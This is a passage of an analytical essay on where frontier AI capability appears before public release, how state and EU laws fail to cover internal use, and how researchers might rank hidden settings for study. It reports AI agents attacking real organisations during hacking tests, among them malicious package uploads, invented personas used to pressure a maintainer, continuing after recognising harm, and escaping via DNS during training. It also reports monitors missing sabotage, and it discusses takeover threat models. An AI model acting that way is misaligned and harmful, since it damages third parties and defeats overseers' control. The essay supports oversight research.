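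All these cases became public, each through a process that reveals some secrets and not others. Ellis explains that cryptographers' employers normally release a secret only when keeping it clearly brings no further benefit. The anthrax letters and the credit crisis became public through the damage they did. The PFAS documents came out because someone with contaminated land found a lawyer willing to sue. This sample would miss hidden dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, or have hurt people who can't trace the cause. It would also miss most of the hidden work that never hurt anyone.

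A few of the secrets that came to light were harmless. GCHQ hid public-key encryption for 28 years and, so far as anyone has shown, did no damage by it. The secret behind DES protected the people who used it. Coppersmith wrote that the reason for withholding the design "lay in the hidden strengths of the algorithm, not hidden weaknesses". As a designer of DES, Coppersmith had an interest in saying so, but Biham and Shamir's independent work supports the claim. Their best attack on the full cipher needed more than 100 trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, each encrypted on the victim's own machine. But strength against this attack doesn't explain the shorter key. The secret was also harmless only to users of DES, because the NSA knew a method that worked against many other ciphers, whose users did not know they were exposed.

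The suspicion of a trap door in DES was thus a false alarm that began with a real sign. Other alarms had worse consequences. US prosecutors indicted Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, for stealing weapons designs to share with China. They never proved this in court, and the judge eventually apologised to Lee. Lee admitted breaking security rules by taking classified files home as a backup, but that is much less serious than spying.

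False alarms can also lead people to miss real ones. At Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium, a new detection system gave ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards no longer checked every alarm. In 2012 three protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through four layers of fencing and hammered on the wall of the storage building before anyone responded.

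Something similar may have happened with Teflon. In 1961 a Canadian medical journal reported that a worker had died after smoking a cigarette contaminated with it. DuPont and the US Air Force called the story a rumour, and the author withdrew the article after another chemical company investigated with DuPont's help. The death probably never happened. But that same year DuPont's toxicologist warned colleagues about effects on rats' livers, and the discredited report can't have encouraged doctors to look further.

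The signs therefore need checking against places where nothing was wrong, and these histories can't provide that comparison. Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage by insiders in which 97% of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague. How useful that is as a warning depends on how many innocent employees also worry a colleague at some point. If a company of 10,000 people had ten saboteurs, and one in ten of the other staff had behaved in some worrying way, the sign would pick out about ten saboteurs and 999 innocent people. Only about 1% of the people identified would be guilty.

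That is still ten times better than choosing employees at random. It would justify discreetly checking someone's access to important systems, but it would be far too weak to justify an accusation. Likewise, in hidden settings, signs that are also common in harmless places can help decide where to look first, as long as looking takes little effort and nobody treats a sign as proof.

A fairer test is to write down predictions before the outcome is known, and Tett came close to this. Her July 2010 article named three important areas that outsiders still largely ignored: algorithmic share trading, the repo market, where banks borrow briefly against securities, and the pension industry. Trading algorithms had already been heavily involved that May, when American share prices crashed and recovered within minutes. The repo market seized up in September 2019, and the Federal Reserve had to lend into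 it. In September 2022 the Bank of England bought government bonds to stop a crisis among British pension funds that had used derivatives. All three episodes were much smaller than the 2008 crisis.

Tett's record is weaker evidence than it looks, because the areas Tett picked were large as well as dull, and something goes wrong in most large markets over a dozen years. Nobody kept a matching list of dull areas where nothing went wrong, or of fashionable ones that failed, so we can't tell how much of the success came from dullness and how much from size.

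## Where does capability arrive first, and where does oversight stop?

Predictions like Tett's depend on knowing where activity is growing and who is watching it. For AI, that means knowing how far a company's internal models are ahead of the ones it sells, and at what stage the law begins to apply to a model. By December 2026, companies and governments had published enough to give rough answers to both questions.

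### How long companies have a capability before the public does

Measuring lead time takes a starting date inside the company and a date of public access, and the company controls both.

The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before staff could use the model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, Anthropic withheld it from general release but gave a small group of partners access for cyber defence.

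Mythos Preview was still unreleased in late June, four months after staff began using it. For most purposes, however, the public was only 105 days behind, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes the network behind it as the most capable the company had ever trained. The lead time was longer for hacking, because Fable 5 has filters that detect cybersecurity tasks and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A single model can therefore have different lead times for different capabilities.

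OpenAI's mathematics model shows that a capability can arrive during training. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August 2026, according to *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?*, a report by the Mexican news outlet N+. On 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward, and it set the model to work on all those still open. On 5 September, eight days into training, the model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down, according to Willison's (2026) account of OpenAI's announcement in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. OpenAI was probably working from an existing network, since eight days is very short for building one from nothing. Even so, a safety check timed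 for the start of internal use could have come too late for this model.

A month later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still described the model as not public on 29 November, 85 days after the Navier–Stokes solution.

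Eighty-five days is a minimum for the model, but perhaps not for the capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November. If GPT-6.2 is as good at mathematics as the original model, the public had that capability by then, even if it did not have the original model. Outsiders could test this more easily if they knew what the original model could not do. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve.

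The lead is sometimes much shorter. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from an internal version of Astra, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September.

Neither date is public for the most worrying capability. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and promptly told the US government. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. But they are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They are withholding their methods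 and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Anthropic had been much more open about similar work in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to find attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at risk. Anthropic had good reason to be secretive about the later discoveries. On this limited evidence, lead time is hardest to measure for the most dangerous capabilities.

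| Capability | First known date inside the company | Public access | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's general ability | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026, through Fable 5 | 105 days |
| Mythos Preview's hacking ability | 24 February 2026 | Fable 5's filters blocked it at release | More than 105 days |
| Astra's mathematics | August 2026 | Early September 2026 | Weeks |
| The later OpenAI model's mathematics | 5 September 2026 | None by 29 November 2026 | At least 85 days, unless GPT-6.2 matches it |
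| Finding the cryptographic weaknesses | Withheld | None announced | Unknown |

The real leads are probably longer than these, because each is counted from the earliest date the company mentioned. Anthropic saw signs of Mythos Preview's strength before 24 February, and Astra could presumably do the mathematics before OpenAI wrote it up.

Calendar time is also a poor measure of what a company can do with its lead. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months, much longer than 105 days, but GPT-4 could not do much of the company's research.

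The sample is also skewed toward capabilities that companies want to publicize. OpenAI has shown off its internal models' mathematical ability since at least February, when it ran one on ten research-level problems for *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Proofs are good publicity, and anyone with the training can check them. A company has less reason to announce that an unreleased model is unusually good at persuading people or predicting competitors' plans.

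Finally, a laboratory that is ahead of the public isn't necessarily ahead of other laboratories. Two companies found cryptographic weaknesses separately, much as academics independently found what GCHQ already knew, so a third company may soon do the same. The joint statement similarly notes that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

### How much computing power goes to internal work

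A company can use a chip to serve customers or to do internal work, but not both at once. If the share of chips used internally rises, more of the company's AI activity is probably happening out of public view, even if it announces no new model.

One such figure comes from OpenAI, which disclosed in 2026 that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold in six months, as Transformer reported. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less, but it could have risen from 0.001% to 0.1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The figure also leaves out other internal work that uses computing power, such as training runs, experiments and safety tests, and it was a test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

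Even a complete split between research and customers would sometimes mislead. A training run counts as research whether the model is for customers or only for staff. Some important internal work also needs very little computing power. The tokens (units of text that a model processes) used to find Astra's ten results would have cost a customer about $2,000 at the rates for OpenAI's Sol model.

At the other extreme, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project used about 10,000 agents on several problems at once and had the solution after 88 hours, according to NDTV Profit's *What's Navier-Stokes?*. If all the agents ran throughout, that is 880,000 hours, or about 100 years, of agent time. Few customers could pay for that much, even if OpenAI sold them the same model. A developer can therefore be far ahead of the public by running more copies of a model, and no one could tell from release dates or a list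 of models.

### Where legal duties begin and end

In 2025, Apollo found that regulators could often read "deploy" broadly enough to include internal use. Kwon and Casper examined four legal frameworks more closely, as they stood in January 2026, and identified three gaps. First, it is often unclear whether a law covers internal use. Second, assessments happen at fixed moments, although internal models change constantly. Third, regulators know far less than companies about which internal models exist and what they do.

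The table condenses their findings, with the law that Illinois has since passed.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Internal use covered? | When must a company reassess? | What do officials or auditors see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | In force for general-purpose models | Probably, but the research exemptions are in dispute | When the company judges that a model has changed materially | A general description of safety processes, and reports of serious incidents |
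| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, if use is "extensive", which the law does not define | Quarterly, and when the company's own criteria say so | Confidential summaries, and incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California, but only for models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours and a register of developers |
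| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Yes, but without demanding standards | Annual outside audits from 2028 | Auditors check whether the company follows its own plan |
| The federal AIREA | A bill | Partly, but with no penalty for purely internal use | Annually, through updates to Congress | Code, training data and weights, on request |

The dates for the state laws come from Transformer and from The Payper's *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA) was introduced in the Senate in September 2025. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

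SB 53 and the RAISE Act both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, then add separate duties for internal use. When a large developer describes the catastrophic risks of internal use, it must include the risk that a model gets around the checks on it. It must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could argue that a model fifty researchers have used for a month is still in development.

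AIREA has a different weakness. Its duty to give the government information could apply to an internal model, but its main penalty, a ban on releasing the model outside the company, would not deter a company that never planned a release.

The EU AI Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper think includes internal deployment. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the market, but under the Act's explanatory text, a model counts as on the market once the developer has built it into a system that is in service. Most internal agents would meet that test, because a model needs tools and access to company systems before it can do much work.

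The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, and systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think the second exemption is narrow and would not cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models.

The exemptions became important after AI agents broke into other companies' computers in 2026. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). This is a serious argument in the Hugging Face case, because hacking exercises are plainly tests and OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved. The argument would be much weaker for an agent that writes the company's code every day.

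The European Commission seems to believe it has power here. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Since August 2026 it has been able to inspect general-purpose models and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). An investigation might settle what the exemptions mean, which is unclear from the Act's text alone.

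**One-off assessments.** A product for customers usually has versions, and each new version is a natural time to test it, but an internal model may have no distinct versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then retrains it and connects it to new tools every day in February. Each change may be too small to require a report under the company's own criteria, but together the changes could make the model much more capable.

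Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports this concern. The model passed its 24-hour review. But as the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out, Anthropic later acknowledged that the most worrying behaviour appeared only during the monitored internal use that followed. Long tasks on networked computers had been hard to reproduce in a test.

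Quarterly reports can also be slow. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI's model resolved more than 100 long-standing problems in less than a month of training. If a company files a quarterly report just before such a month, the regulator may hear nothing official about it until the next one, three months later.

The EU's code comes closer to solving this problem. It requires a new assessment when certain things change, such as the tools a model can use or the computing power it uses to answer. But the company still judges whether a change is large enough to matter.

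A regulator often can't demand information about a model until it has shown that the law covers that model, but it needs information about the model to show this. AIREA is the clearest example, since it would let officials ask for a model's weights but give them no way to learn that the model exists. New York's register will show officials which companies develop frontier models, but not which models those companies use internally.

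In California, companies send their quarterly summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, where a single adviser reviews them, according to Transformer. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these summaries public, but companies opposed this and lawmakers dropped the requirement. The law sets no minimum standard for the summaries. If one described something alarming, the adviser could alert the attorney general, but the governor could not order the company to stop.

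SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. The RAISE Act has no such protection. Kwon and Casper consider whistleblower protection essential, because an employee may be the only reliable source on whether a company is telling the truth. By comparison, US nuclear regulators keep their own inspectors at power plants, with live access to monitoring data.

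### Why the Hugging Face break-in may not have been reportable

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 was in force in July 2026. It requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", which it defines narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in injured nobody, and nothing public suggests damage on that scale.

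Another part of the definition comes closer to fitting. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got round the company's controls during exercises meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. But OpenAI could reply that the agents were cheating on a test, and that this showed no greater risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage.

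Transformer quotes Mackenzie Arnold as concluding that the incident seemingly would not qualify under SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. Arnold blamed a threshold so high that almost nothing meets it. The EU's code has a lower threshold, because it requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model involved. But this requirement helps only if the EU AI Act covers the model, which depends on how the dispute over research is resolved.

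Lowering California's threshold would produce more reports, and an office with one AI adviser could soon have more than it could read, so it would also need more staff. If the threshold stays where it is, officials will keep learning about serious near misses from company announcements.

The cryptographic discoveries don't fit the state definition either, since nobody lost control of a model and no harm had occurred. The government heard about them because the companies chose to tell it. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency then asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In a joint statement that suggests they have continued, the companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.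 If the report is right, the agency's request was a rare attempt by a government to influence what a company does with a model before release.

### Could rules about release widen the gap?

State laws require a public report before release, but reports on internal use are confidential. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a June 2026 essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that safety measures aimed at release can make things worse. Barnes raised a similar worry a year earlier.

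The essay is mainly about AI takeover, whether by a system with goals no human shares or by one that serves a handful of people. Its argument has three steps:

1. A company starts using an AI internally to do AI research, and the AI helps build a stronger successor.
2. The first AI's goals largely determine the successor's, so a hidden flaw, or a loyalty to a few people, can pass from one to the next.
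3. By the time the successor is ready for release, it may be capable enough to appear safe in tests, win the political argument over its own release, or escape. Competitors will also be pressing the company to move quickly.

On this view, the useful time to intervene is before the first AI starts automating research. Delaying release at the end does little to prevent a takeover. It also leaves the public and most of the government knowing less about what AI can do, gives outside researchers weaker models to study and work with, and gives more power to the few people who can use the strongest ones. The essay therefore recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, a footnote suggests releasing them to the public *before* using them for that research.

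The argument is persuasive about when to intervene but less so about the laws. The essay lists the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the RAISE Act among measures that have delayed release or could, but the delays it describes had other causes. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily, and according to the model's system card, even the company's own safety policy did not require this. The US government restricted Claude Fable and GPT-5.6. SB 53 requires a report before release, but a company can write much of it while still testing the model, so the requirement may cause little delay. Anthropic published more than 300 pages about Fable 5 on the day it announced the model.

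The most obvious objection to early release is that the public could misuse the model. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces misuse over the following weeks or months, but its author is unsure about the longer term, because early release also lets more people find dangers and build defences. The author considers the risk of catastrophe from models like Mythos Preview quite low, and tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training.

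The cryptographic discoveries are a strong counterexample. An attacker with the right model might need only days to exploit a mathematical weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, expect replacing the affected cryptography in their own systems to take until 2027, even after speeding up the work, and smaller organisations will probably take longer. Releasing a model that could find such weaknesses would help attackers well before most defenders were ready.

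Companies have partly avoided this choice by releasing models without their most dangerous abilities, as with Fable 5. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, initially restricting its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The public gets most of the benefits the essay describes, but outsiders learn least about the abilities that most need scrutiny.

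**Faster AI research by others** is plausibly the biggest downside of early release, according to the essay. Competitors can use a public model to do their own research, or train their models on its output. Dangerous systems would then arrive sooner, and the leading company would have a smaller lead and less room to slow down for safety. The author still guesses that the benefits of release are greater, and suggests blocking the use of public models for frontier AI research.

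Anthropic has begun to do this with Fable 5, which has filters that detect requests about building frontier models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that run large training runs, and pass them to an older model. Anthropic's reason is that other developers might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. This is a sensible reply to the worry about competitors, but it conflicts with the essay's main aim. According to the essay, a small gap between internal and public models is most important in AI research. The filters widen that gap, because Anthropic's own researchers can use the full model for such work while outsiders get an older one.

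Delaying release could still be worthwhile if it led companies to slow their internal work too, as the essay acknowledges. OpenAI's pause in internal work on Astra in August is some evidence that companies will do both. To make this less dependent on a company's goodwill, Kwon and Casper suggest applying the security and safety requirements for a released model to any comparable model in internal use. A company could then not avoid those requirements by keeping a model to itself, though regulators would still have to find out that the model existed.

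## How can a researcher rank hidden settings for study?

To rank hidden settings, a researcher first has to list the places where models run, including dull ones and ones that seem safe, because researchers can't study a setting that nobody has listed. Even careful surveys of the field had no way to record where a model was running.

### From an inventory to a ranking

Most of these six steps need only published documents:

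1. List every setting in which a model runs, from its first training run to its public release. Include places outside the developer, such as a contractor's servers.
2. Note when each setting gets new capabilities, what the model has permission to do there, and which safeguards are on.
3. Write down who would notice a failure, and how soon.
4. Look for exemptions, where a rule stops short of the setting, and for silences, where people who must know something publish nothing.
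5. Describe a catastrophe in detail and ask which setting it would need.
6. Rank the settings, and repeat the exercise when the models change.

A useful answer to the question of who would notice a problem specifies who reads the alert and whether that person can stop the run, rather than just naming "the company". Before the Hugging Face breach, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue.

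Omissions are easier to find by comparing two accounts. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for disclosing worrying behaviour, with six reports from the previous six months. California's attorney general later sued the company and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The two counts may be based on different definitions, and no court has tested the allegation, but an outsider can still ask why the counts differ.

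A researcher can distinguish settings that otherwise look alike by working backwards from a catastrophe to the conditions it requires. Someone who wanted to build a secret loyalty into a company's next model would need access to its training, which no customer has. A fraud that depends on millions of people trusting a chatbot requires a public product. To escape and do serious damage, an agent would need to run on a strong model, have a route to the internet, and have time to act before anyone steps in. These last three conditions can occur together in internal use and, less obviously, in safety tests.

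### An illustrative scoring rule

One way to put the settings in order is to multiply four estimates. The rule is only an illustration, and nobody has validated it:

score = chance that a dangerous capability is present × chance that a failure goes unnoticed × harm × share of the risk removed per unit of work

Harm is on an arbitrary scale, and a unit of work could be one researcher for one year. The score then estimates how much harm one more year of work would prevent. The example below uses invented numbers.

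| Setting | Capability present | Failure unnoticed | Harm | Share removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public chatbot | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Internal research agents | 0.6 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.15 |

Work on internal agents scores 2.5 times as high as work on the chatbot, although each year of it removes only a quarter as large a share of the risk. The chatbot would rank higher if that share fell below 0.002, because at 0.002 the score for internal agents is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 × 0.002 = 0.06, the same as the chatbot's. A researcher who expects to spend most of the year negotiating for access to internal agents should probably study the chatbot.

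Secrecy raises the score by only 25% on balance, because it makes a failure five times as likely to go unnoticed but makes the work a quarter as effective. The rest of the difference comes from the internal agents' greater capability, so a hidden setting with a weak model would hardly deserve priority.

Multiplying averages can mislead when two factors rise and fall together. Suppose the internal agents are equally likely to be weak or strong. For weak agents, the chance of a dangerous capability is 0.2 and the chance that a failure goes unnoticed is 0.1. For strong agents, the chances are 1.0 and 0.9, since an agent that can break into a server may also be able to hide its tracks. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, as in the table, and their product is 0.30. But the true chance of both is the average of 0.2 × 0.1 and 1.0 × 0.9, which is 0.46, so the score rises from 0.15 to 0.23. A researcher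 can avoid this error by estimating how likely a failure is to go unnoticed *if* the dangerous capability is present, about 0.77 in this example.

The scores also look more exact than they are. Suppose each of the eight estimates in the table has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and the errors are independent. Then there is only about a 68% chance that internal agents should have the higher score. A researcher could be 90% sure of the order only if one score were about twelve times the other. Scores within a factor of ten of each other are close to a tie, so a researcher can reasonably choose between those settings based on skills and access.

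METR divided the problem differently when it assessed the agents that four companies were using internally in early 2026. It asked whether those agents could begin operating on their own without anyone at the company knowing or approving, which it calls a "rogue deployment", and judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity. Means correspond to capability, and opportunity roughly to the chance of going unnoticed, but the scoring rule has no factor for motive. The rule therefore overrates settings where a model could do harm but has no tendency to. A researcher with evidence about motive should multiply by that as well.

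When estimating the chance that a problem goes unnoticed, a researcher should also count cases where someone notices it too late to prevent the harm. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself but still had to rebuild machines.

### Testing the rule on 2022 and 2023

It is easy to design a rule in 2026 that picks out the failures of 2026. A fairer test of the rule would use only documents public at the end of an earlier year, and would score settings where nothing later went wrong as well as those where something did. For example, the alleged theft at Google had begun by the end of 2022, but it can't count as evidence for that year because the public didn't know about it yet.

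In 2022 every setting would have scored very low for the risk of a rogue agent. Cotra's Magma scenario could have put internal use on the list, but by Cotra's own account the models of the time weren't capable of it. A setting's score stays low when the chance of a dangerous capability is close to zero, however secret the setting is.

By the end of 2023, researchers had more evidence. OpenAI's definition of deployment had left out use by its own staff, Anderljung and colleagues had warned about theft and internal use, and Anthropic had judged that merely possessing then-current models posed no significant risk of catastrophe. These invented estimates are roughly consistent with those documents.

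| Setting, end of 2023 | Capability present | Failure unnoticed | Harm | Share removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored weights (theft) | 0.05 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Public chatbot (misuse) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Internal agents (acting alone) | 0.01 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |

Theft of model weights ranks first because researchers could draw on ordinary security practice, and RAND did publish its work on securing weights in 2024. Internal agents rank last. Someone who used the rule in 2023 would have had no strong reason to study them immediately, which is a partial defence of the people who didn't.

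The exercise would have been more useful for showing what to watch for. On these numbers, internal agents rank above public chatbots once the agents' chance of having a dangerous capability exceeds 0.04, and above stored weights once it exceeds 0.1. A group that had written down these thresholds could have checked each new model against them, and might have started work before METR and Apollo did in 2025.

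These estimates date from 2026, so they can't be free of hindsight. A language model whose training data ended in 2022 could make estimates without knowing what happened later, although it would probably share the blind spots of the people who wrote that data.

The list of settings would have been harder to get right than the scores. Before GPT-4's release, outside testers examined whether it could spread by itself. People naturally saw such tests as a protection against dangerous models, so only someone who read "every setting in which a model runs" unusually literally would have listed the tests themselves as a place where a model might do harm.

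### Hacking tests with the safeguards off

To measure how well a model can hack, testers switch off the filters that would stop a customer from using it to hack. They give it a difficult target and often let it work for many hours. This combination preceded the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI was not the only organisation using it.

After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. In all six, Claude's task was to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Irregular, a firm that builds such tests, had supplied the environments. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access,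 but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four of the runs, the fictional company had the same name as a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data. Claude continued even after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real.

Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. Fifteen real systems installed the code in about an hour, before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. The model used a password from one of the fifteen to get further into a security company's systems.

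An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

These runs are good evidence of how long a failure in a test environment can go unnoticed. The earliest was in April, and Anthropic found the runs in late July. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected the attacks. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its search had missed. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

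Spot checks would have been little help. Six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or about one in 23,500, so an auditor who read 100 runs at random would have had a 0.4% chance of finding a bad one.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told something false. By September, after learning more, it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its attack and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but made little difference to what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that stopped by itself may have done so by chance, since it continued the attack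 in most reruns.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed that its models might behave this badly. Anthropic had never tested them on a hacking exercise that could not be solved within the permitted targets and gave mixed signs of being real. When researchers built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. A monitor that checked models' written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness also missed the PyPI attack, because it judged from the reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

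A similar incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of two hacking exercises with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July 2026. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

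The internet connection here was deliberate. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it says it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Its general security system detected the traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped everything within an hour. The attacks had started four days after OpenAI announced that its own test had led to the Hugging Face breach.

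In a further investigation that AISI published on 23 October, researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model attacked just as often when the summary made clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. It could agree that an attack would be harmful and then attack anyway. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes Anthropic's own replays from a particular point, in which Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with between 0 and 13% for three other models.

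So motive varies greatly between models, and a setting that was safe with last year's model needs a new score when a different model arrives. The gap between 83% and 13% also suggests that Mythos 5 is an outlier, which limits what we can conclude from these incidents about AI agents in general.

Test environments also score well on the last factor of the rule, because some of the most useful precautions are old ones, such as checking a network connection, that don't require anyone to understand a model's motives. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had really been cut off from the internet.

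### Other candidate settings

New abilities can appear within days of the start of a training run, well before any check timed for internal use. Failures can also appear during training. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI exploited an error in DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses, to reach the live internet. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. METR reported in October that OpenAI had left some training runs unmonitored. OpenAI says it now monitors all its frontier runs that use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success.

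OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run. Outsiders can comment on what this documentation should contain without access to a run, but to learn whether a company's monitors work, they would need the kind of access METR now has to OpenAI's largest run.

**Outside evaluators.** Developers give other organisations access to unreleased models so that they can be examined independently. Each new evaluator narrows the oversight gap at the developer but adds another place where a model could misbehave or be stolen. State laws on frontier AI put their duties mainly on developers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made after the incidents, including requirements for partners that run its unreleased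 models without safeguards against hacking. Evaluators could do something similar by publishing how they isolate models and who monitors their tests. They can study their own practices without a developer's permission, so this work should be unusually tractable.

**Restricted-access releases**, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners, fall between internal use and public release. Kumari recounts that the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 in June 2026, then lifted them, and that Anthropic restored access for a limited group of approved American organisations. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, access is by invitation and comes without the public version's filters.

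The users are few and vetted, and the developer can normally see what they do. But independent researchers can't repeat a partner's tests, and partners may have commercial reasons not to disclose failures. Unapproved users can also get access, as a private chat group did with Mythos within a day of its announcement.

**Military and intelligence use.** Failures here could kill people directly, and secrecy is normal. The EU AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Agencies may also learn of new capabilities early, as the US government did with the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in cryptography. GCHQ kept even a harmless discovery, public-key encryption, secret for 28 years.

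Most researchers can do little about this setting beyond reading contracts, budgets and laws, so it would score poorly for them. It might come first for an official with a security clearance or for the staff of a legislative committee that can demand documents. The share of risk that a year of work removes depends on who does the work as well as on the setting.

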